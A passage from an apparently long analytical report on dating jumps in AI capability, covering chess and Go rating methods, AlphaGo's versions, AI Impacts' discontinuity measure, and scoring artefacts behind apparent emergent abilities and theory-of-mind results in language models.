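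The general rise since the 1980s is less certain than the comparisons between rivals because, as Edwards had noted, an improvement shared equally by all players would not show in game results. Dangauthier and colleagues replied that knowledge spreads unevenly in a large pool, so some of the gain may show. But their model also centers its initial estimate for every newcomer on 1200, whether the player started in 1850 or 2000. If newcomers were getting stronger, that assumption would hide part of the rise. Dangauthier and colleagues proposed letting the starting level vary by year.

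### How smoothing spreads out a step

Suppose an online program gains exactly 300 points on 1 May and is otherwise constant. A rating estimated from one month's games alone would have a standard error of 50 points, and the random walk allows a typical change of about 35 points a month. If every month's results match the program's true strength, and the record extends well before and after May, the estimates are as follows.

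| Month | True rating | Forward-only | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| March | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| April | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| May | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| June | 300 | 225 | 250 |
| July | 300 | 263 | 275 |

The smoothed rating starts to climb months before the jump, and its largest monthly gain is 100 points instead of 300. In that column alone, the jump looks like a few months of fast progress. More games help, but even with four and a half times as many each month, the smoothed rating rises by only 180 points between April and May. The forward-only rating lags after the jump but stays flat before it, so plotting both gives some protection against dating the start too early. The smoothed rating does give the right total gain when measured from well before the jump to well after it.

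Gaps between playing dates blur a jump further, because Whole-History Rating draws a straight line across them. A program that returns much stronger after a long absence therefore appears to have improved steadily during the absence. Coulom's example was Crazy Stone, a Go program that improved greatly in 2007. In the Go forum thread *Whole History Rating*, a reader called prokofiev was puzzled that the graph put a large part of the rise in a period without games. The reader then worked out that the curve shows the most likely past strength given all the later results, and called this a feature.

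Spreading a rating change across the gap between results makes sense for a person who may have been studying in the meantime, but it gives the wrong shape for a program that someone replaced overnight. The error bars do little to reflect this problem. With the drift Coulom used for the Crazy Stone graph, a 100-day gap adds a standard deviation of only about 39 points at its midpoint, on top of the uncertainty at the two ends. A sudden 300-point change early or late in the gap would put the program's true rating far outside that band.

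### Ratings from the quality of moves

Chess records usually include the moves as well as the result, so a researcher can grade the play directly. Grading moves doesn't require a chain of shared opponents between eras, and it can detect an improvement that all players made at once.

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), Guid and Bratko used the engine Crafty to examine more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. From the twelfth move on, they subtracted the engine's value for the champion's move from its value for the engine's preferred move, then averaged the differences. They left out positions already clearly won or lost, where players often choose a safe move over the best one. José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average loss, 0.101 of a pawn per move, and Wilhelm Steinitz the highest, 0.230.

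Capablanca also preferred simple positions, in which mistakes are rarer. Guid and Bratko therefore measured each position's difficulty by how often the move Crafty rated best changed as it searched deeper, and by how much those changes mattered. When they estimated each champion's errors on positions of equal difficulty, Vladimir Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca.

Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the champions it was used to evaluate. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (2011), Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with Rybka 3, the engine behind the 2008 jump. Capablanca still came first and Steinitz last, but Fischer did significantly better, and Garry Kasparov overtook Anatoly Karpov. The average losses differed considerably between engines. For one position from 1914, ten programs searching to the same depth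 gave values from −0.35 to +0.20 of a pawn. A series of move-quality scores therefore needs to use the same engine at the same depth throughout, because a change in either will look like a change in the players.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the whole list of available moves instead of just the best one and the one played. If a move is worse than the best by δ, after an adjustment for how far ahead either side is, their model gives it the probability

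p = p₀^(1/y), with y = e^(−(δ/s)^c),

where p₀ is the probability of the best move. Stronger players have a smaller s, which makes them more sensitive to small differences. To see the effect, take a position with only two moves, one half a pawn worse on the adjusted scale. With the fitted values for players rated 2700, the model expects the better move 86% of the time. With those for players rated 1600, it expects it 75% of the time.

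Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009 between opponents with nearly equal ratings. Players rated 2600 had an s of 0.087 in both earlier periods and 0.089 in the latest. Only two players had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, while thirty or more usually did in the 2000s. Many people attributed the increase to drift in the rating scale, but the stable fits suggest that the new players really were that strong.

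With the grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja, they then converted expected error per move into an Elo-like number. The formula in Regan, Macieja and Haworth's *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* is

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error.

It puts Morphy's 59 most important games at 2344 and the final stage of the St Petersburg tournament of 1914 at 2575. By this measure, Morphy was well below the leading players of two generations later, whereas the results-based curves make him look strong beside them. The move-based comparison is better evidence about absolute level, because results-based ratings rely on chains of opponents, and few of these connect 1858 with 1914. But it is noisy over short periods. Between the Linares tournaments of 1993 and 1994, Karpov's number rose by 348 points and Kasparov's fell by 332, and neither change is good evidence of a jump in ability.

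The method also has a ceiling of 3571, the most that a move with no detectable error can score. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the depth they used, played at about 2650 to 2700. If a much stronger program found a good move that Rybka misjudged, the formula would count it as a mistake. Using a stronger engine to assess the moves raises the ceiling. Agreement between several engines is weaker support than it seems, because engines tend to make the same mistakes, as Haworth, Biswas and Regan note in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* (2015).

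### One rating per version, or one per date

A rating should vary with time only if the system it describes can change. A frozen version on fixed hardware cannot change, so any movement in its rating is noise or a change in the scale, like the drift in Deep Rybka 3's rating on the Swedish list. Coulom recommends fixed ratings for computers. Treating each version as a separate player pools all its games into one estimate and puts no smoothing penalty on the difference between versions. In the invented example, entering the program as one version before May and another after it gives ratings of 0 and 300. Four months of games on each side would give each rating a standard error of 25 points.

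If an operator updates a service without changing its name, the service needs a rating that varies with time. A single rating would average the old and new systems. For example, a service rated 0 for 24 months and 300 for the next six would get a rating of around 60 if it played the same number of games each month. Updating the rating as results arrive does no better if the method assumes constant skill. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) explains that the estimated uncertainty under such a method eventually becomes so small that the rating barely responds to real changes. If the operator announces the date of an update, the analyst can start a new entry for the updated system from that date. Otherwise, the fitted curve can show that the service improved, but its slope is poor evidence that the improvement was gradual.

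Both kinds of rating work better when some frozen versions stay in the pool, because games against them can reveal an improvement that all the current programs share.

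## AlphaGo and the measurement of jumps in years of progress, 2013 to 2021

AI Impacts studied how often many technologies jump ahead of their trends, as a rough guide to whether AI might do so. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Its collection omits AlphaGo, the Go program that is the most debated AI case, but AlphaGo's developers published enough ratings to attempt the same calculation.

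### AI Impacts' procedure

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a jump, and investigated those it could find data for. It worked through each case in five steps.

1. They chose a metric, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They avoided obscure metrics that someone could have constructed to contain a jump.
2. They collected the best value they were confident of at each date. If a record lay somewhere between 10 and 12, they entered 10.
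3. At each new record, they judged whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and where it began. If a series was flat until 1967 and steep afterwards, the trend for a 1992 record might start in 1967.
4. They worked out the size of the jump in years, measured from the previous record.
5. They reported every jump of more than ten years, and called those of a hundred or more "large". A researcher then judged whether each one departed clearly enough from its trend to be "robust".

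The rate in the third step is the average gain between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, not the slope of a fitted line. This makes the arithmetic easy to check, but an error in either endpoint changes the calculated size of the jump.

### How many jumps there were

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps, since one event can raise several metrics. Only 20 of the 88 were robust. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years.

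The count depends heavily on the early data. Two cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, while Whitney's famous gin of 1793 is only 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts suspects that the two earlier jumps reflect how little anyone knows about older gins.

The choice of metric matters as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. The 1858 telegraph was about 2,000 years ahead for a short message, but a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

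A jump measured against one trend can disappear when measured against another. Royal Navy ships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which steepens towards infinity at a fixed date, than to a straight line or an exponential. The *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend, compared with about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential one. None of the navy's own ships was a jump relative to the hyperbolic trend.

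A metric can also jump even when the technology behind it improves gradually. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop. Once their range was long enough, the transatlantic speed record reflected all those earlier gains in speed at once.

Progress accelerated at many of the jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. An analyst who finds a jump therefore has some reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

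### AlexNet

Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI. The largest jump AI Impacts found in chess came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress. In image recognition, many people regard AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, as a breakthrough.

In the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet then mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this jump at three years of progress if the error rate falls linearly, four if it falls exponentially, and six if its reciprocal rises linearly. AI Impacts prefers the last two assumptions, because going from 50% to 49% wrong should be much easier than halving an error rate of 2%.

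All three estimates are under ten years, but the earlier trend is based on a single year's gain between two competitions. If the 2011 winner had done slightly better or worse, every estimate would change considerably. The estimates are good evidence against a jump of several decades on this test, but they don't reliably show how many years the jump was.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, which described Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" as a particularly important case to check. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs played better than human beginners. But Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that these early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

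Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards for strong amateurs, with a separate scale for professionals. One amateur rank equals roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start, so it is possible to rate a program from a few games against people. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* bounds programs' strength using public matches since 1989. Each human loss suggests a minimum strength for the program, and each human win suggests a maximum. At the end of 1997, for example, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap. One won and two lost, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

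These bounds combine ratings from different national systems and results from programs run on very different machines. One event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors less than a year later.

In 2006 programmers introduced a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many simulated games from it. Go programs could then make good use of faster computers for the first time in several years. By 2015 the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on the KGS server. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016), Miles Brundage saw a slowdown in the improvement of the best KGS ranks over the preceding years, then a burst of progress as programmers added neural networks. He reports that Facebook's darkfmcts3 gained two or three ranks within months to reach 5 dan, and that an experimental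 version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016.

### Four versions and their ratings

AlphaGo, developed by Google's AI company DeepMind, combined tree search with two neural networks, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, rated it in a tournament against Crazy Stone, Zen and three other programs, at five seconds a move. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games. Such one-sided results give a poor estimate of the gap in strength, so the rating relied partly on less one-sided games, in which the other programs had a four-stone handicap or AlphaGo played in weakened variants.

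Silver and colleagues connected the scale with human players by anchoring it to the European champion Fan Hui's rating of 2908. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones, and the calculation included all ten games. AlphaGo's overall score of 80% implies a lead of about 240 points, close to the 232-point gap between its rating of 3140 and Fan Hui's. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone does not depend on this anchor.

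In a second paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four versions together, again at five seconds a move. They kept the older programs at their earlier ratings.

| Version | Result that made it known | Rating | Hardware in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3144 | 176 graphics processors (GPUs) |
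| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3739 | 48 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 5185 | 4 TPUs |

The first two ratings have some support from games against people, though only fifteen were played. AlphaGo scored 80% against both Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, so its rating gain between the two versions should equal the gap between the players' ratings. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3500, about 590 points above Fan Hui, and AlphaGo gained 595.

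The later ratings depend on matches between versions of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches because otherwise AlphaGo's ratings would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They did not mention including Master's 60 online wins, and a perfect score would not have set an upper limit on its rating anyway. In chess, the gap between two Stockfish versions was 60% as large on a rating list that included other engines as in the developers' own matches. If Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 670 points.

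Master used far less hardware during play than Lee, so faster playing hardware cannot explain its improvement. More training compute might, but the table lists only the hardware used for play. It therefore excludes the computing Zero used to learn from 29 million games against itself over about 40 days.

### Which date to use

AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 5–9 October 2015. *Nature* received the AlphaGo paper on 11 November and published it in its 28 January 2016 issue, 16 weeks after the match. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began on 9 March.

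The first two versions of AlphaGo are five months apart if both are dated by their matches, and the gain is about 120 points a month. Using the publication date for the first version and the match date for the second shortens the gap to six weeks and raises the gain to more than 400 points a month. The choice of date also changes the order of events, because Zen reached 7 dan in January, three months after AlphaGo beat a professional but before *Nature* published the result.

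Master's date is less certain. The paper places it in January 2017, but DeepMind (2017) also credits "Master" with the May defeat of Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. If the name covers one fixed version, that version existed by January, but if DeepMind kept training it, the rating of 4858 could belong to either month. Zero can only be dated to no later than 18 October 2017, when DeepMind announced it.

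If Master is dated to January, AlphaGo gained about 110 points a month after the Lee Sedol match, almost the same rate as before it. An analyst who drew a new trend through the first two versions would have found Master on that line and recorded no further jump. AlphaGo gained at least 36 points a month from Master to Zero, and more if Zero was ready well before October. The ratings therefore look more like an acceleration lasting at least 15 months than a level shift, though self-play bias may account for part of the acceleration.

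### The jump under different baselines

Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, is the natural starting point for AlphaGo's jump. One way to measure the earlier trend is to compare it with GnuGo, which was rated 431 in the same 2016 tournament and uses search methods that predate Monte Carlo tree search. If GnuGo represents the level of 2006, the best programs gained 1,498 points in nine years, or 166 a year. A stronger program may have existed in 2006, which would make the trend slower and AlphaGo's jump larger in years of progress.

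The second baseline runs from Handtalk, at 6 kyu at the end of 1997, to 6 dan in 2015. That is a gain of 11 ranks in about 18 years, or 0.6 ranks a year. In the tournament, the ten ranks between GnuGo and Crazy Stone correspond to about 150 points each, so the longer trend is 92 points a year.

| AlphaGo, late 2015 | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at 166 points a year | Years at 92 points a year |
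|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 1 GPU | 2181 | 252 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| One machine, 2 GPUs | 2738 | 809 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| One machine, 8 GPUs | 2890 | 961 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| Many machines, 176 GPUs | 3140 | 1,211 | 7.3 | 13.2 |

AI Impacts would also subtract the time since the previous record. Crazy Stone's version dates from 2015, so at most about nine months had passed. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui jumped by roughly seven years on one baseline and twelve or thirteen on the other, and only the second exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

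AlphaGo's jump looks smaller when measured in handicap stones instead of rating points. Running on one machine with 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, which amounted to three free moves under the tournament's rules. This suggests a lead of about four ranks, or six to seven years of progress at 0.6 ranks a year. The same baseline measured in points gives 10.4 years. The estimates differ because a rank seems to be worth more points among strong players than among weak ones, so converting the old trend into points makes it look slower than it was.

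Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast implies no jump. Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off, which makes AlphaGo slightly late on Yamashita's trend. Progress had slowed after 2011, so part of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was a return to the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures from the latest record, so it counts that return as part of the jump.

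A missing version would also have made this jump look larger. If DeepMind had kept the Fan Hui match secret, the record would have gone straight from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Lee, a gain of 1,810 points. Even at the faster rate of 166 points a year, that gain equals 10.9 years of progress, and the jump would have been about ten years instead of seven.

### How much was hardware

Brundage argued that hardware accounted for much of the gain. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, which used none, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. But the one-GPU version is an extreme case. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, while going from 2 to 176, along with many more ordinary processors, added only another 402. A modest machine was enough for most of AlphaGo's lead. (The ratings for one and two GPUs come from games at two seconds a move, so their distance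 from Crazy Stone is approximate.)

Facebook's darkfmcts3 supports the same conclusion. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine version of AlphaGo, and reached 5 dan, one rank below Crazy Stone's best.

The variants of AlphaGo help divide up the software gain. On one machine, AlphaGo rated 1457 without either neural network, 2416 with the policy network added, and 2890 with both. The hardware and software gains do not simply add up here, the way they roughly did for Rybka 3, because the GPUs do nothing without networks to run.

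Other teams were already using networks to choose moves. DeepMind's researchers had published one in 2015 that won 11% of its games against the program Pachi without any search, and AlphaGo's policy network won 85%. The value network was the newer idea. If a rival had combined a policy network as good as AlphaGo's with ordinary search in 2015 and reached a rating of 2416, the jump to the version that beat Fan Hui would have been 724 points, or a little over four years of progress at the faster rate.

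### Yudkowsky's and Christiano's readings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve abruptly, saw AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess, as a sign that advanced AI might be near. In his view, a neural network method had advanced computer Go at least a decade ahead of its trend, which showed that sudden progress is possible.

The ten-year figure comes from the 2016 paper, in which Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was "at least a decade away". They were describing expectations and did not fit a trend. Not everyone shared those expectations. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a long wait, but Brundage reports that the games researcher Michael Bowling said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question.

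Paul Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large investment in a neglected problem. Small teams with small budgets had set the earlier trend, so it was a poor guide to progress once a rich company took an interest. If he is right, a jump of this kind would be weak evidence about problems on which many companies already spend heavily.

The staffing figures support Christiano's position. Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, against one or two at Facebook. But Go was less neglected in other respects. According to computer-go.info, growing numbers of programmers had worked on it full time since about 1990.

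The two readings can both be true of Go. A large investment can produce sudden progress, and the ratings are consistent with a jump of several years' progress, whatever its cause. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether to expect similar jumps outside Go. The answer depends on whether the gain would have been as abrupt if spending had risen gradually.

Evidence on that point would have to come from DeepMind's own versions between 2014 and October 2015, with the date, staff and computing power for each. If their strength rose steadily as the team and its computing power grew, the public jump came mostly from investment and the gap between published versions. A sudden rise when the value network was added, with staff and computing power unchanged, would support Yudkowsky's reading. The published variants cannot provide this evidence because they are the finished program with parts removed,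 not dated earlier versions.

AlphaGo Zero's training is the only part of AlphaGo's history with a nearly continuous record. The program started from random play and overtook AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, and Silver and colleagues describe the learning as smooth throughout. On a chart with one point per published version, the same progress would look instantaneous. But all of it happened in a single training run, with the method and machines already in place, so it can't be used to measure what more money or a new idea contributed.

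Brundage suggested testing the effect of hardware retrospectively by running Crazy Stone or the experimental version of Zen on a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's. If they had come close to AlphaGo's strength, the case that investment explained the jump would be much stronger. The best comparison would have been darkfmcts3, which also used neural networks, but it had gone offline by March 2016.

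## Sudden abilities and changing versions in language models, 2020 to 2025

Researchers measure language models mostly with written tests, which, unlike games of Go, need someone to decide what counts as a right answer. Between 2020 and 2025, the choice of scoring rule repeatedly affected whether and when a capability seemed to appear. Developers also kept replacing the models behind the same product names, sometimes without announcing it.

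### Abilities that appear at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size mainly by training compute.

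On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as much. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models still scored at chance, and Google's PaLM rose above it only at 2.5 × 10²⁴. The two PaLM models on either side of that rise differ about tenfold in compute, so the threshold could lie anywhere between them. Similarly, when versions are missing from a system's history, a jump can be dated only to somewhere between the known versions on either side of it.

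A sharp rise in ability with model size is also different from a jump over time. OpenAI published small and large GPT-3 models together, so a rise between them does not show a change over time. Such a rise affects the historical record only when a frontier model passes the size threshold, and that date depends on who trains a large enough model and when. Wei and colleagues add that the threshold can move, because better training data may produce the same ability in a smaller model.

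### How exact-match scoring produces a leap

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of these leaps came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in a sum they may be single digits. Let p be the probability that the model gets one token right. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), then

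p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative,

and p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the test accepts an answer only if all L tokens are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the score is

exact-match accuracy = p^L.

A test that counts wrong tokens would instead report about L(1 − p), which changes in step with p.

Suppose a developer releases five versions a year apart, p rises by 0.1 each time, and every answer is ten tokens long.

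| Version | p | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | |
| Year 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| Year 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| Year 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% | 7.9 points |
| Year 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% | 24.1 points |

The model's exact-match score rose about 3.5 points a year up to the fourth version and 24.1 points in the following year. By the formula for jump size, that is a jump of nearly six years. There is no jump when progress is measured by wrong tokens. Using an exponential trend for the exact-match score also removes the jump, because the logarithm of that score, p^L, is L times the logarithm of p. On that scale, the last year's gain equals only nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

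Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test with 100 questions, the first version would score zero about nine times in ten, and the second slightly more than half the time. If both scored zero, a chart would show two years at zero followed by a rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whether the whole answer was correct, the sharp rise became smooth. When they still required fully correct answers but generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

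They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. To find candidates for emergence they used a score from the benchmark's creators:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes).

The score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst, and it is high if one or two steps account for most of the rise. In the invented example, the same five models give a score of 4 for p and 6 for exact match. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules produced any candidate emergent abilities. In a separate hand-labelled list, two rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. One was exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the right option has the highest probability and zero otherwise.

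The multiple-choice rule also hides gradual progress. If the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question rises from 45% to 55%, the mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared distance between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, its emergent abilities disappeared. They also deliberately produced an apparent jump in networks that reconstruct images. The networks improved smoothly in average error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

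### What the reply left standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they could not check the Word in Context result.

Exact match can be the right measure, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong character may not run. If per-token accuracy rises smoothly from 0.8 to 0.99 on ten-token answers, the share of usable answers goes from 11% to 90%. Someone who wants to know when people could start relying on the model should date that change, but it is poor evidence that the underlying progress sped up.

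Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss curves to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise, so finding a smooth curve afterwards does not show that a jump was predictable. They also pointed out that the lack of partial credit cannot explain emergence on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. The all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule partly answers this objection, because it makes the mark on a single question change suddenly, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions change at about the same model size.

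Two other explanations treat some of the leaps as real. One is that the power law has breaks. The other is that models learn many separate small skills, and a task becomes possible once a model is large enough to have learned every skill the task requires. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that such effects could coexist with the one they describe. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the reply did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as models grow, and describes them as hard to predict from smaller models' results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

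Dating a capability jump is more reliable when the same answers are scored in at least two ways. A jump that appears under both exact match and a continuous measure is much better evidence of a change in the model than one that appears only under exact match.

### Dating theory of mind by version

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tried to date the appearance of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, by testing successive versions of one product. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 short stories modelled on tests for children. In half of them, someone finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". In the other half, someone leaves an object in one place and another person moves it while the first is away. The model has to complete sentences about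 what is really there and what the character believes.

Research assistants wrote new stories because the models might have seen the originals in training. Each story also had a reversed version, with the right and wrong answers swapped. A model solved a task only if it answered all six questions correctly, three for each version.

Kosinski posted the preprint on 4 February 2023 and revised it six times by November 2024. The results changed a great deal between the early versions and the journal article, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024).

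| Model | February 2023 preprint | March 2023 revision | 2024 journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, davinci-001 (May 2020) | about 30% | about 40% | 0% for older models as a group |
| GPT-3, davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 70% | 0% for older models as a group |
| GPT-3.5, davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | | | 20% |
| GPT-4 | | 95% (March 2023) | 75% (June 2023) |

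The date given for the first sign of the ability changed between versions of the paper. The February abstract put it in January 2022 and said that models from before that year had virtually no ability, although the text gave davinci-001 about 30%. The March revision moved the date back to May 2020. In the journal version, the first model to solve any tasks dates from November 2022. The largest gain also moved, from between davinci-001 and davinci-002 to between ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* quotes another set of results for what appears to be the same study: 10% for the first two versions, 35% for davinci-003 and 90% for GPT-4.

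The comparison with children also changed. Kosinski matched the model's score of 70% to the performance of seven-year-olds in February and six-year-olds in March. The model's score was the same, so the difference came from the children's results he used for comparison.

The journal version was stricter, requiring a model to solve all eight stories in a task: the false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. This is exact-match scoring again, with eight stories in place of L tokens. If success on each story were independent, a moderate improvement from 82% to 96% of stories would look like a leap from 20% to 75% of tasks.

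But more chances to fail cannot by themselves explain why davinci-003 fell from 93% to 20%. A score of 93% on six questions implies that the model answered about 98.8% of single questions correctly, again assuming independence. At that rate, it would still score 75% on eight stories with three questions each. The new stories must have been much harder for davinci-003 than the old ones. A model that had learned to answer with the label on the bag, or the place where the character last saw the object, would pass many of the original tasks and fail the controls.

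The stricter rule therefore gives a more credible date, although the June date for GPT-4 is only an upper bound. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and the journal's figure is for the June version. The March version scored 95% under the old rule, but that is weak evidence of how it would have done under the stricter one.

### Small changes to the stories

Within weeks of the first preprint, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had argued that its tasks could too easily be passed for the wrong reasons. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to Kosinski's examples that should have reversed the answer. In one, the popcorn bag is transparent, so Sam can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% when the story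 said that Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Asked about the person who had moved the cat to a new place, the model gave the old place 99%.

For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", the right answer, when the prompt asked what Sam loves eating. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported the wrong answer because the prompt contained two spaces before one of its sentences. If one typing error can change a test's result, the test needs many variants of each question before researchers can use it to date a capability jump.

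Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, it makes little sense to credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because it has probably memorised answers. On this view, the version history shows when models began to pass a particular set of stories, but not when they acquired theory of mind.

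Kosinski had taken some precautions against shortcuts. GPT-3.5 solved only 11% of 10,000 tasks when the words of the story were put in random order, so it was using more than word counts. But a model can use word order and still follow a fixed pattern, so this control does not resolve Ullman's objection.

A failure can also have more than one cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. If so, a later version could start passing because it had learned about transparent containers, with no change in how it tracks beliefs. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcomed Kosinski's added controls but asked for tests of other explanations,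 such as learned associations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), large models such as GPT-4 pass a standard false-belief test but do not always pass reworded versions.

### The apparent fall of GPT-4 in 2023

Changes in scoring can produce falls as well as jumps. In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first draft, they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

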